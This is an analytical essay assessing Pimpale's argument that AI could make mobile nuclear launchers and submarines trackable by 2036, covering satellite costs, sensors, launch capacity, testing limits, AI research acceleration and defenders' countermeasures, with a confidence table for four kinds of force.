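In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Pimpale argues that complete surveillance of nuclear forces has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of that cost pays for mental work. For example, satellites use star trackers to work out which way they are pointing. The parts may cost a few thousand dollars, but a finished tracker can cost more than $100,000 because its makers sell few of them and must recover research and testing costs. Military products also need extra paperwork and staff with security clearances.

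Pimpale's longer essay says that a satellite constellation that could follow lorries across a whole country "is buildable today" without help from AI. Detecting submarines would require radar and laser satellites, better sonar processing and many underwater drones, all working together. The essay estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could set up such a system in two to four years, including at least a year or two for new satellites.

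AI could also help to develop new sensors. If a state covered its launchers' roads with tunnels of metal mesh, which blocks radar, satellites might detect the exhaust gases leaking out. They would shine laser light of two slightly different colours through the air, only one of which the gas absorbs, and compare how much of each came back. Satellites already study the atmosphere this way, but nobody has shown that one could detect a single lorry's exhaust. The launcher's crew could also counter this by switching off the engine or running ordinary lorries through the same tunnel.

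### Would costs really fall tenfold?

Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The companies spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on producing what they sell. If AI made all the research, development, administration and sales free and nothing else changed, total spending would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of its present level, a two- to threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs, including technicians, materials and components, by about 70 to 80 per cent.

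Pimpale expects components to get cheaper for the same reasons as the finished product. This is reasonable for star trackers but less convincing for the tens of thousands of radio modules in a large radar antenna, whose price depends heavily on manufacturing methods. A tenfold fall is possible, but the accounts support a smaller one.

Some of the problems at sea also can't be solved by making satellites cheaper. Pimpale writes that lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, but that figure is for lasers carried by aircraft. Almost no light from that depth would reach a satellite.

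### Factories, rockets and tests

Pimpale considers factory output the biggest uncertainty, because much of what experienced workers know is never written down. American industry can already produce reconnaissance satellites quickly, at about 100 a year for the NRO, but it is unclear whether it could build radars with large antennas at the same rate.

Launch capacity is less of an obstacle, at least for the United States. The world launched about 4,900 tonnes of payload in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Space cargo costs could plunge more than 90 pct by 2040* (2026), and annual capacity could reach 9,100 tonnes by 2030. A constellation of 500 one-tonne satellites would take up about a tenth of the 2025 total. But China can't use SpaceX's rockets, and all other launch providers together carried only about 1,200 tonnes of that total. The same constellation would take up about 40 per cent of their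 share.

Testing is much harder to speed up. An attacker would need about 300 tests without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one launcher in 100, which would take nearly six years at one test a week. AI can run simulations faster, but tests against real launchers still depend on how often a rival sends them out on exercise.

### How fast AI is speeding up research

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the best evidence on the pace of AI progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the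 current acceleration to AI's help with the research. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Part of Pimpale's argument has become stronger. Pimpale assumed that AI would be able to automate most programming and much design work by the mid-2030s, and that date now looks too late. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

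But the same evidence shows that progress can speed up much less than the work behind it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to work about ten times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, and new ideas get harder to find. Experiments with satellites take months or years, while those in software can take hours.

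Suppose a new satellite takes five years, with two for design and software and three for building, testing and launching. If AI made design and software ten times faster, the project would still take 3.2 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.6 times as fast. To do much better, AI would have to speed up manufacturing and testing as well. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, AI might shorten the slow steps in ways no one could predict from past projects.

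### The defender has AI too

Pimpale's argument depends on one country having a large lead in AI. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at about seven months and adds that it could reverse. Seven months is shorter than the year or two needed for new satellites, so China could have AI as good as the attacker's original system before the attacker launched anything, and could use it to hide its missiles and submarines better.

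Pimpale replies that leads in AI may grow, because better AI helps build even better AI and because companies may guard their secrets more closely. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are more exposed than China, since they have no strong AI industries and would probably depend on freely available foreign models.

On land, the defender needs very little AI. Pimpale accepts that a state could cover a few hundred miles of remote government road with metal mesh and opaque cloth within months, which would defeat radar and cameras. The mesh would also block phone signals and satellite navigation, so a government would probably put it over public roads only in a crisis. At sea, a new class of submarine takes five to seven years even with advanced AI, so the defender would have to rely at first on operating its existing submarines differently.

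A state that hides its launchers in a fixed network of covered roads gives up much of the advantage of a vehicle that can use any road in the country. Pimpale compares such a network to the costly shelter schemes that the United States considered for its MX missile and then abandoned. An attacker would also know where to concentrate its search, and could attack the whole network if it had enough warheads.

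### The outlook to 2036

The confidence levels in the table are judgements, not model outputs. They allow for continued rapid progress in AI, but not for the loss of most satellites in a war.

| Force | Most likely position in 2036 | Confidence | What would change the outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in garrison | The United States and China can check every known garrison several times a day, in any weather | 95% | States roof over their garrisons and disguise departures, or keep much of the force dispersed all year |
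| Dispersed launchers | No state can locate all of Russia's or China's launchers at the same moment | 90% | Long blind tests in which satellites keep track of disguised lorries among decoys and heavy traffic |
| Submarines near port | The United States and China notice nearly every departure from a known open port within hours | 90% | More covered piers, tunnels and convincing dummy hulls |
| Submarines on patrol | No state can locate all of another major power's submarines in the open ocean at the same moment | 95% | Repeated detection of a slow submarine 100 metres or more down, confirmed by its navy's records |

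For launchers in garrison, more satellites will mainly reduce the time before a rival notices that they have left. That improves strategic warning, but it also makes it more dangerous to rely on keeping launchers in garrison during peacetime. If Russia or China began to keep a large share of its launchers in the field all year, that would suggest its planners had reached the same conclusion.

Dispersed launchers will probably lose the most protection over the decade. The United States has perhaps a 75 per cent chance of being able to follow a typical launcher on open roads for several hours by 2036. It is less likely to be able to find all of a country's launchers at once, though the chance is higher against North Korea, perhaps 20 per cent, than against larger countries. The performance of the satellites due in 2028 will be the most useful early evidence. Delays, small antennas or poor results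 against slow vehicles would lower these estimates.

Submarines near port will be easier to photograph but not much easier to follow, because a picture of a departing submarine is of little use unless something nearby can track it underwater. A steady rise in the number of long-range underwater drones waiting outside ports would therefore improve tracking more than another hundred satellites would.

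Submarines on patrol will remain the hardest to find. Some Russian and American submarines also operate under sea ice, which satellite radar and lasers can't penetrate. Confidence in this forecast is slightly lower, at about 90 per cent, for Russian and Chinese submarines in their bastions, where the search area is smaller. Any breakthrough there is more likely to come from sonar and drones than from satellites.

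Pimpale's most speculative candidate is a detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off in enormous numbers and that no shielding can stop. Nearly all of them pass through detectors too. One detector in Japan uses 50,000 tonnes of water, although a recent experiment used only 3 kg of detector material to detect neutrinos from a reactor. Distance remains a severe problem, because a detector 10 km from a reactor receives 250,000 times fewer neutrinos than one 20 metres away. A small detector that could pick up a submarine-sized reactor from several kilometres away would be a reason to reconsider the outlook for submarines.
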